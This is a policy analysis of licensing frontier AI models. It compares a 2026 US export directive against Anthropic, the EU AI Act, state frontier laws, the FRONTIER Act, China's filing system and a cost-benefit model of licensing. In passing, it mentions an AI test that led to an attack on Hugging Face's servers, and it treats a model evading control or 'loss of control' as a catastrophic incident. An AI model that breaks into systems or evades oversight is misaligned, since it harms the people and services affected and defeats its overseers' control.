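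Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Neither commitment requires companies to get the government's consent before releasing a model. But the accord doesn't limit the Commerce Department's export powers, so officials could send another letter like the one in June.

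### How the episode compares with a licence

For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence in the strict sense, because it could have been prosecuted for serving a foreign customer without one. OpenAI never needed a licence in that sense. The table compares both cases with what a company could normally expect from a licensing authority.

| Part of a licence | Anthropic, 12–30 June | OpenAI, 26 June–8 July |
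|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None for which models needed a licence | None |
| Application | Anthropic could apply for an individual export licence | No formal application; OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities |
| Reasons | No details of the security concern in the first letter | A general concern about hacking |
| Deadline | None announced; one official spoke of a few weeks | None announced; OpenAI hoped for "the coming weeks" |
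| Appeal | No ruling; a customer sued and then dropped the case | None under the executive order, which creates no enforceable rights |
| Withdrawal | Immediate, by letter, after release | No formal permission to withdraw |

The government could stop a release, set conditions and take a model off the market, which are the powers that make a licence effective. But the arrangement lacked a licence's protections for the applicant. The government's internal checks were also light. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the directive and that the law didn't require them to.

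Transformer calls the result the "worst version" of a licensing regime because the decision was arbitrary and came only after customers had started to rely on the models. It still thinks the government should probably be able to stop truly dangerous models, as Anthropic has argued, but through a new law with formal tests and agreed thresholds. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

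Both critics suspect that politics played a part. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and wanted to label the company a risk to its supply chain. The Center for American Progress also gives a hypothetical example in which a government names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's. There is some evidence that the directive was not simply revenge, since Lutnick lifted it after 18 days and the administration also held back OpenAI, with which it was on better terms. But improper motives are very hard to rule out when a government gives no reasons.

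Discretion let the government act quickly. It took two models off the market within hours, and two weeks later it could restore access for selected defenders without waiting for a rule change. An authority that had to hold a hearing first would have been much slower, though a statute could allow emergency suspensions and require the hearing afterwards.

The events of June are weaker evidence of how a statutory regime would perform. The government published no test results, so outsiders can't judge whether officials assessed the models correctly or whether the pause prevented any attacks. There were only two cases, both under one administration, and neither produced a published decision on an application or a court judgment. A statute could fix the secrecy and lack of deadlines that drew complaints. It would do less about informal pressure, because officials with the power to refuse a licence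 could still hint that they might use it.

The November rule on foreign data centres that rent out advanced chips at least has published criteria. BIS issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence above a stated amount of computing power. A similar threshold for hacking ability would be harder to write. But a company that rents out chips can now look up whether its supplier needs a licence, while Anthropic had no way to check whether Fable needed one before the letter arrived.

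## What laws require instead of a licence

Legislatures have mostly chosen slower and milder tools than the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. They require companies to assess their own systems, publish safety plans, report accidents or hire auditors. Nearly all of them let the developer decide when to release a model. China is the main exception, although it officially calls the procedure a filing. The table compares the main choices, including a voluntary agreement and the FRONTIER Act, an American bill that Congress hasn't passed.

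| Law or agreement | Who must act | Before or after release | Who checks | Can an authority refuse or halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Providers, with some duties for deployers | Assessment before, monitoring after | Usually the provider itself | Can't refuse, but can order a withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers | Both | The European Commission | Can't refuse, but can restrict or withdraw |
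| Frontier laws of California and New York | Mainly large developers | Safety plans before, incident reports after | State officials | Neither |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Both | Outside auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Can't refuse, but can suspend in an emergency |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies | Continuing | External auditors | Neither |
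| China's generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public | Mainly before | The provider, then regulators | Both, in practice |

### Self-assessment in the European Union

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. A company that sells a safety controller for water mains would go through these steps:

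1. It sets up a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reports.
2. It builds the controller to meet the Act's rules on risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and writes technical documents that show how.
3. Its own staff check that the procedures, the documents and the actual design process comply.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the same mark that European toys carry.
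5. It registers the controller. Most high-risk systems go into an EU database, but those for critical infrastructure go into a national register.
6. It monitors the controller in use, and repeats the assessment if it changes the system substantially.

Unlike a licence, this doesn't require an official to see anything before the controller goes on sale, so a provider that does the assessment badly can start selling as soon as one that does it well.

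In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, providers assess their own systems. The exception is biometrics, where a provider needs an outside check unless it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. The check is done by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to test products, which can refuse a certificate. European law already requires notified bodies to check the safety components of lifts, such as brakes, whether or not they contain AI, yet software that protects a city's water main may need only its provider's own assessment. The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment partly by the certifiers' limited experience outside product safety, and presents it as a choice for an initial phase.

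Authorities have more power after the sale. They can demand the documents, order the provider to fix the controller, or take it off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the controller seriously disrupts the water supply, the provider must report the disruption within two days of learning about it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A controller that goes on sale before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply. A private water company could therefore buy a controller in November 2027 and run it for years without an assessment.

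The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on time, on 2 August 2026. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold for systemic risk. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because models do not need the Commission's approval before release, the burden of finding problems stays with the Commission.

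### Frontier laws in the American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can release a risky model and still comply if its published framework allows it.

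New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Illinois lawmakers passed a third frontier bill, SB 315, before the federal proposals appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California also passed laws that year on independent verification and AI auditors. Such checks can make a published safety plan more trustworthy, but they work like a licence only if a bad report stops a release.

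New York softened its rules, Montana dropped its shutdown duty, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new Colorado law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Its safety rules for the most powerful models began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released on 4 June. That draft would have required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months and, for three years, frozen state laws on how companies build AI, according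 to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). As many as eight committees would have had to consider it, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up.

The bill applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. Larger companies have more duties, and companies in each tier of this table must also meet the duties of the tiers above it.

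| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A public report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

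The bill lets officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms give smaller models a dangerous ability, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as such an incident but doesn't define the phrase. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it doesn't exclude loss of control during tests. If the two OpenAI incidents of 2026 qualified, the company's reports would have been due by 23 July for Hugging Face and 15 August for the Medicare portal. The second date is 26 days before OpenAI contacted the Australian government. As in the Kill Switch Act, though, the deadline doesn't shorten the weeks that can pass before a company notices an incident.

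#### Auditors and verifiers

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

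The verifier would send a report at least every six months to the company and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any weaknesses, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether the plan is adequate. The company must send its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

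A company that missed these deadlines could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. But the bill sets no express penalty for a company that replies on time that it intends to do nothing. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Those rules might close this gap, though the bill lists them among the rules for verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

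The bill does create a licence for the verifiers. To get one, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for its assessments. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the organisation verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Because the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, a careless verifier would have more to fear from losing its licence than from being sued by victims.

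Registration also differs from a licence, because the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting a complete disclosure statement. A large developer needs a current statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but the statement only covers matters such as owners, addresses and contacts. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

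#### Suspending a model

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers training and internal use as well as release, so it could stop a dangerous test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The procedure has four stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
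2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and the government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, that lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.

Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to 10 years. Orders cover modified versions of the model and, in most cases, later models trained largely on its outputs. An order would probably not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights, because it applies only to the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them.

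How much power this gives the Secretary depends on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which doesn't clearly require the disaster itself to be close. A model with poor safeguards arguably presents a material risk from the day it goes on sale, so on that reading the Secretary could suspend almost any seriously dangerous model. A court might well require something more urgent, since otherwise the word "imminent" would add very little.

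The procedure would fix several faults of the directive against Anthropic by giving the developer reasons, a deadline and a hearing, and by sending Congress a copy of the order within three days. But the bill requires publication only of final orders, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A provisional order as short as Anthropic's 18-day licence requirement could therefore begin and end without a public explanation or a judge's decision.

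The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government might still be able to send another export letter by saying it was worried about foreign spies rather than a catastrophe. If the letter gave no specific reasons, that claim would be hard to disprove.

#### After the November elections

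The bill hasn't become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the original package could reach a vote in December. Democrats have since won both chambers, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 has to be reintroduced.

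Trahan is already rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The new version would require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The July text would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. Her 19 November outline would instead let stricter state laws survive, but she had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

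The July text's second area includes any state requirement that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before releasing a model, if the aim is to reduce catastrophic risk. The text would therefore stop states from creating a model licence for that purpose, which a minimum standard would allow, and it would not create a federal licence.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so they would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

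At least one member of Congress, Representative Pramila Jayapal, wants to require a licence. Her National AI Charter Act would make AI companies hold a public charter, much as national banks do, and get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, and every charter would need reapproval after 10 years. But the proposal is a framework with no bill text, and it doesn't define an "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

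### The White House accord

The only new federal commitments on outside audits are in September's voluntary White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. A company that breaks its commitments might be embarrassed, but it would owe no fine under the accord and could keep selling its models.

The companies agreed to hire their auditors before settling minimum standards for internal controls, so an auditor would at first check a company mostly against its own rules, like the yearly auditor in the FRONTIER Act. The accord's main value may be that some firms will already know how to do audits if Congress later makes them compulsory.

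### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this rule to chatbots and similar services for the public. A company first assesses its own service against a detailed national standard. Reviewers must check a sample of at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions must be acceptable too. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

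The company sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials can test the service themselves before passing the file to the national office. A service that passes gets a filing number, which it has to display. A company that builds its service on a model someone else has already filed usually goes through a simpler local registration.

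Legally, this filing is weaker than a licence, because the older rules on algorithms, which the 2023 measures refer to, let a company file within ten working days after it starts providing a service. In practice, companies wait for clearance. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when regulators cleared the first group of services. The authorities can also order a company to correct or suspend its service. For public chatbots, the filing therefore works as a licence, since it involves prior permission, conditions, inspection and withdrawal.

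Whether the procedure is called a filing or a licence still matters to applicants, because China's law on administrative licences requires officials to decide within a fixed period, give reasons for a refusal and tell the applicant how to appeal. Regulators can avoid those duties by treating the procedure as a filing. A company that waits for months may then not know whether officials have refused its application or are still reviewing it. American developers faced a similar problem in June.

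China's system is also a poor model for controlling the dangers that Smith had in mind. Its standard concentrates on content, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A sample of 1,000 answers can show whether a chatbot often says forbidden things, but it reveals very little about the risk of a rare, catastrophic failure. The rules also exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a power grid's dispatch controller would need no filing.

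### How audits and reports compare with a licence

A licensing authority bases its first decision on evidence from before the release. Auditors return after the release, so they can catch a company that cuts its monitoring team a month after approval. Incident reports also let an authority compare companies. If five developers each report four incidents a year, a fault that looks like bad luck at one may be obvious among the 20 reports. A new regulator could use such patterns to write better licence conditions.

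Audits and reports can also begin before anyone agrees on how safe a model must be. An auditor can describe a weakness and leave others to argue about whether it is acceptable, while a licensing official has to approve or reject the model. A shortage of auditors doesn't delay a release, although people may then use the model for months before anyone outside the company has examined it.

This delay is the main reason audits can't replace a licence for the most dangerous models. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, a company could release a model the day after its verifier's report. The next regular report might come six months later, and the company would have another 30 days to send the government its response. The verifier has to report sooner only if it learns that its last assessment no longer holds. If the company had published the weights, people around the world could easily copy them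 in those seven months. A licence could keep the weights private until someone had checked the model.

A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer when the evidence is unclear. Under an emergency power like the FRONTIER Act's, the model stays on sale until the government has enough evidence to act, and much of that evidence comes from the company.

Another weakness of audits is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, roughly half of it for consulting, while approving accounts that concealed the company's debts. The FRONTIER Act forbids large developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the result, and its verifiers would have to prove their independence. But only a handful of companies would be large enough to need a verifier, so losing one client could ruin a verifier. Licensing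 officials don't lose business when they refuse an application, though they may face political pressure.

### Licensed infrastructure

None of these laws requires anyone to run AI on licensed infrastructure. The European Union has cybersecurity rules for data centres and cloud companies, but they don't restrict high-risk AI to approved facilities. China requires a telecoms permit to run a commercial data centre, whatever the customers do there, and the permit doesn't require a second safety brake. The American export rule of November 2026 requires licences for some access to advanced chips, but its purpose is to keep computing power from China, and a water utility in Ohio could still run its valve controller on any computer it liked.

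The pending bills would not change this. The FRONTIER Act contains no rules for data centres. Jayapal's framework would bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. That would reduce the conflict of interest that Heim and colleagues described, but it would not give a data centre a way to stop a faulty controller.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would still let states regulate how organisations use AI, as long as the states put no duties on developers about how to build, test or release a model. A state could therefore require its water utilities to run their controllers in licensed facilities.

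## The argument for licensing and the objections to it

Most existing laws let the developer decide when to release a system. Supporters of licensing want a public authority to make that decision for the most dangerous systems, and their argument has five premises:

1. Some AI systems could cause harm too large or lasting to compensate.
2. Liability, audits and incident reports act too late or too weakly to prevent that harm.
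3. A regulator can tell acceptable systems from unacceptable ones in advance.
4. The harm prevented is worth more than the cost in delay, lost competition and lost open research.
5. Safeguards can keep the government from abusing its power to refuse.

The argument for licensing works only if all five premises are true. If regulators can't tell which systems are dangerous, for example, licensing only adds delay. The premises may also hold for software that runs a power grid but not for a general-purpose model, or the other way round.

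### Harm that nobody could repay

Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model that helps criminals do $500 billion of damage. Even if the victims took everything the company owned, they would recover only a tenth of their losses. The company therefore has much less reason to be careful than if it had to pay for all the damage. Money also can't replace people who die. Malgieri and Pasquale apply the same reasoning to rights such as privacy and equality, and argue that some wrongs are too serious to put right with compensation.

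Guha and colleagues doubt that AI models add much to the worst dangers. They recall the alarm in 2010 when researchers announced what one of them called the first life form to come out of a computer. Congress held a hearing, and commentators predicted that amateurs would build viruses at home, which didn't happen. In 2023 a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology caused similar alarm about chatbots. Students without scientific training spent an hour questioning several chatbots, which named four possible pandemic pathogens and gave advice on how to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They conclude that what matters is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do, and that stricter control of laboratories and raw materials might achieve more than control of models.

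This is a strong objection to licensing a model for what it can recite, but a much weaker one to licensing agents, which can do things a book can't, such as break into Hugging Face's servers. The comparison with Wikipedia also used models that are now several generations old. But no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of the example above, so for frontier models this premise still depends on a forecast. A sensible licence would at least require a test of marginal risk, meaning how much more people can do with the model than without it.

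### Whether fines and lawsuits come too late

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that rich companies often treat fines as a routine business expense. Suppose a company can earn $500 million by releasing a model before it finishes the safety tests. If the fine is $1 billion but regulators catch only a third of offenders, the company can expect to pay about $333 million and still make a profit. A licence requirement changes this calculation because the company can't lawfully earn anything from the model until it has done the tests.

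Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, describes a longer-lasting incentive to keep the regulator's trust. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from old ones, so even a very profitable company depends on approvals it has yet to win (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). AI companies probably have the same incentive, since customers tend to move to the newest models.

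A ban after release can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, an AI companion app, and then against ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but they report that many users suffered emotional distress when they lost the services. By then the authority could only block the apps or leave them available, and either would harm users. It could have avoided this by examining the apps before people came to depend on them.

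Opponents reply that governments should first use the laws they have. In the week of Altman's 2023 testimony, the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity published *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, which points out that four federal agencies had just promised to enforce existing law against AI companies. A legislature could strengthen those laws with larger fines or compulsory insurance. Carpenter and Ezell write that many industries have both approval rules and liability, so a country can use both.

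Larger fines would help until they exceeded what the company could pay, which is the problem in the $500 billion example. Insurance would help further, but an insurer would have to judge the model before covering it. The insurer would face the same difficulties as a licensing authority and have less power to demand evidence.

A licence required only for release can also come too late. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and that barriers to release would do nothing about them. A development licence would cover internal use, but it would cost more and interfere with research much earlier.

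### Whether a regulator can judge systems in advance

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs. The table applies those conditions to a frontier model and a grid dispatch controller.

| Condition | New drug | Frontier model | Grid dispatch controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the product | Yes, a particular molecule | Partly, because updates and added tools change it | Yes, between updates |
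| It can identify the companies involved | Yes | The developer, but not everyone who builds on the model | Yes |
| Testers know which harms to look for and how to measure them | Mostly | Only for some harms | Mostly |
| The regulator can see whether a company runs the tests | Yes | Only with access to the company | Yes, at the site |
| It can see unapproved development | Usually | For the largest training runs | During inspections |
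| The industry is small enough to supervise | Yes | Yes, at the frontier | Few suppliers but many sites |

The third condition is the hardest to meet for frontier models. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver and have standard ways to measure the damage, but nobody has a complete list of the harms from frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell also note that the risks may spread from one place to another, and that several companies may each control part of a system's development and use.

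Guha and colleagues also argue that standards are harder to set for general-purpose models than for cars. Engineers can design a crash test because they know how cars crash, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. Developers also update their models frequently, and an update can fix one fault and introduce another. Requiring a new licence for every update would soon create a backlog at the authority and delay fixes for users, but if updates never required one, the licensed version would soon be out of use.

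The FDA's experience with medical devices offers a partial answer. By August 2024 it had approved 950 devices that use AI, the first in 1995. It has begun to let manufacturers describe in advance how they will update a device, so that one approval also covers those updates. But these devices do narrow jobs, and Guha and colleagues warn that the FDA's methods and timetables may not suit frontier models.

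Regulators would also have trouble hiring people who understand the models, because AI companies want the same people. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest charging applicants fees, as the FDA does, to pay for the staff. Schuett and colleagues think that officials with limited expertise can judge a company's safety practices better than they can write detailed rules for it. That is plausible, since it's easier to find a flaw in a company's plan than to design a better one. But judging practices instead of writing detailed rules would make regulators depend heavily on what the company tells them.

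A regulator that makes mistakes can still do more good than harm, depending on how many it makes and how serious they are, so none of this shows that its judgement would be useless.

### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

For each system that applies, a licence pays for itself if:

*p* · *s* · *H* > *D* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B*

Here *p* is the share of systems that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous systems that the regulator catches, and *H* is the harm one dangerous system would do. The left side is therefore the harm the licence prevents on average. On the right, *D* is the loss caused by delay, *f* is the share of safe systems that the regulator wrongly refuses, and *B* is the benefit people lose from each wrong refusal.

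Take some invented numbers. One system in 50 is dangerous (*p* = 0.02) and would do $500 billion of harm. Delay costs $1 billion, the regulator refuses a tenth of safe systems, and each safe system is worth $20 billion. The cost is:

$1bn + 0.98 × 0.1 × $20bn = $2.96bn

If the regulator catches half the dangerous systems, the gain is 0.02 × 0.5 × $500bn, or $5 billion, and the licence is worth having. If it catches only a fifth, the gain falls to $2 billion and the licence does more harm than good. With these numbers, the licence breaks even when the regulator catches just under 30% of dangerous systems, so whether it is worth having depends on how good the tests are.

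A regulator can also change the pass mark. The table keeps the other numbers the same and compares four ways of running the scheme.

| Tests and pass mark | *s* | *f* | Gain | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | 0.2 | 0.1 | $2.00bn | $2.96bn | −$0.96bn |
| Better tests | 0.5 | 0.1 | $5.00bn | $2.96bn | +$2.04bn |
| Weak tests, refusing only the clearest cases | 0.2 | 0.02 | $2.00bn | $1.39bn | +$0.61bn |
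| Better tests with a very strict pass mark | 0.8 | 0.5 | $8.00bn | $10.80bn | −$2.80bn |

The strict regulator catches the largest number of dangerous systems but does the most damage, because it also refuses half the safe ones. A regulator with weak tests can do some good if it refuses systems only when the evidence is very clear. Refusing systems at random would always do more harm than good here, since *s* would equal *f*.

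The weakest part of this calculation is *p*, because nobody knows what share of future models will be dangerous. If it is one in 500, a regulator that catches half of them prevents only $0.5 billion of harm per application, at a cost of about $3 billion. If it is one in five, the same regulator prevents $50 billion of harm per application. A supporter and an opponent of licensing can therefore reach opposite conclusions by disagreeing only about *p*.

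The formula also leaves out some effects. If people could download a similar open-weight model a few months later, refusing a license would delay part of the harm rather than prevent it. Refusing dangerous models would also lose any good they might have done, though with these numbers that adds only $0.2 billion to the cost when the regulator catches half of them.

#### Delay

*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), an article against licensing from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, contrasts model development, which often takes months, with safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. Suppose the $20 billion model is useful for two years before something better replaces it, and any delay comes out of those two years. A five-year review would then end after the model had been replaced. Each year of delay would cost people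 $10 billion, so the $1 billion in the example covers a review of about five weeks.

The FDA works faster than that. Guha and colleagues report that its median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, compared with 2.8 years for all applications between 1986 and 1992, though the agency may have saved some of that time by accepting less evidence. Even 10.1 months would be too long here. The delay would cost about $8.4 billion, and wrongly refused systems would raise the total to $10.4 billion, which is more than the $10 billion of harm that a regulator would prevent by catching every dangerous model. An essay in the legal publication Lawfare adds that new ideas build on earlier ones, so a delay today also slows later work.

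An AI licence would therefore need a much shorter review than a drug or an aircraft gets. A regulator could save time by examining a model while it trains. But US law makes it hard for an agency to move quickly. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support restrictions on dangerous models but consider slow federal rulemaking one of the largest obstacles to approval regulation.

#### Protection for incumbents

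Americans for Prosperity calls licensing a "regulatory moat" around OpenAI. A start-up that might have built something better can't afford the lawyers and tests that a company with billions of dollars can. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half at one with $40 million.

Evidence from other licensed industries partly supports this worry. Guha and colleagues cite a study that estimated the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.141 billion, although that figure includes the research itself. They also cite a 2015 White House report, which found that occupational licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupations. The evidence on quality is mixed: some studies found better service after health occupations became licensed, while others suggest that quality improves less with each further tightening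 of requirements.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest firms, and only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model anyway. Americans for Prosperity argues that an exemption would give start-ups a reason to stay below the threshold. Malgieri and Pasquale also warn that a small company can make a very risky system. Size is generally a poor guide to risk. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a bill that licensed only companies with very large numbers of users would not have covered it.

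An exemption based on how dangerous the model is, rather than how large the company is, would avoid the second problem but not the first. A start-up with a dangerous model would have to pay for the same tests as Microsoft. A government could reduce this disadvantage by charging fees in proportion to revenue and running the most expensive tests itself. Taxpayers would then be paying part of the cost of the start-up's product, which they may reasonably dislike.

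#### The interest of a cloud seller

Microsoft had a second commercial interest in its proposal, because it rents out data centres. A rule that frontier models may run only in licensed facilities would send customers to companies that can meet the standard, and Microsoft was better able to meet it than almost any other company. A licensed cloud company would also have to check who uses the models it hosts, which could give Microsoft information about rival developers' customers.

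Microsoft's commercial interest in the blueprint is a reason to examine the details carefully, but it doesn't show that the blueprint is wrong. Microsoft would also take on inspections and duties it doesn't have now. A legislature could limit the company's advantage by letting any operator apply for a license, including a water utility with its own servers, and by having an outside body conduct the identity checks. It should also keep cloud companies from writing the standards for their own industry.

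#### Open research

Licensing could make it harder for outsiders to study AI models. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), a researcher's blog post, credits open-source work with most of the recent progress in AI safety. That is a very strong claim, and the post gives no measurements to support it, but researchers can certainly do more with a model they can take apart. Guha and colleagues note that openness has helped people find and repair flaws in security software, and they worry that licences would make it harder for users to expose harm. Toner points out that while a model waits for approval, the company's staff have access to it but independent experts don't.

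A licence could require developers to give outside researchers access during the review, which would answer Toner's objection fairly well. But that access wouldn't replace the freedom to download a model and experiment without permission. If the authority refuses to let a developer publish the weights, research that needs them will stop or move inside the company. This is a real drawback of licensing, though a smaller one if the rule applies only to a few of the most dangerous models, because researchers can learn a lot from weaker ones.

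#### Rivalry with China

Americans for Prosperity also warns that licensing would let China close the gap with the United States. This would make *D* larger in the inequality, because the country would lose some of its lead, as well as the use of the model, with each month of delay.

How much a licence would reduce a country's technical lead depends on what it delays. If a company needs permission only to sell a model, its researchers can use the model to build the next one during the review, so the lead may hardly shrink, though the company would lose revenue that pays for research. A licence to train would slow the research directly. China also restricts its own companies, which in practice wait for clearance before they open a chatbot to the public.

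Mark and Scher argue that approval rules could even strengthen the American position, since a government may not want developers to hand valuable technology to its rivals. A licence that required strong protection of a model's weights would make theft harder. If a Chinese laboratory can steal an American model on the day training ends, the United States gains little from training it quickly. But a legislature could require better security without creating a power to refuse releases, so this is only a modest argument for licensing.

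### Whether a government would abuse the power to refuse

Americans for Prosperity asks whether a conservative search engine called TUSK would have got a licence for its chatbot, GIPPR. It worries that officials could punish companies whose products they dislike. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says the threat of refusing a licence might be enough to pressure companies. If a company can't earn anything from a model until the government approves it, officials can ask for almost any concession in return. They might start with requests about safety and later make requests about what the model says.

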